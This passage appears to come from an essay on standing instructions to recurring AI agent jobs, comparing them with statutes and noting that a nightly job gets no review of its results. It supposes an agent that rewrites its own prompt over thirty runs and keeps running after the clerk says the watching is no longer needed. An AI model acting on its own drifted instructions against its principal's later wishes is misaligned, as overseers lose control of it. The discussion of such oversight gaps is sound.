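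Organizations need some instructions to outlast the people who give them. A statute, for example, can stay in force long after the legislators who passed it have died. By the same reasoning, the gas company's instruction would belong to the company and survive the employee's departure. But officials and judges apply a statute to particular cases, and may notice when it produces an absurd result. The nightly job would be comparable only if somebody looked at some of its results.

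It can even be unclear which instruction is in effect. After thirty runs, an agent that revises its own prompt may be working from text that has little in common with the clerk's original sentence. If the clerk then writes in another conversation that the district no longer needs watching, the next run may still start, using a prompt the model wrote.
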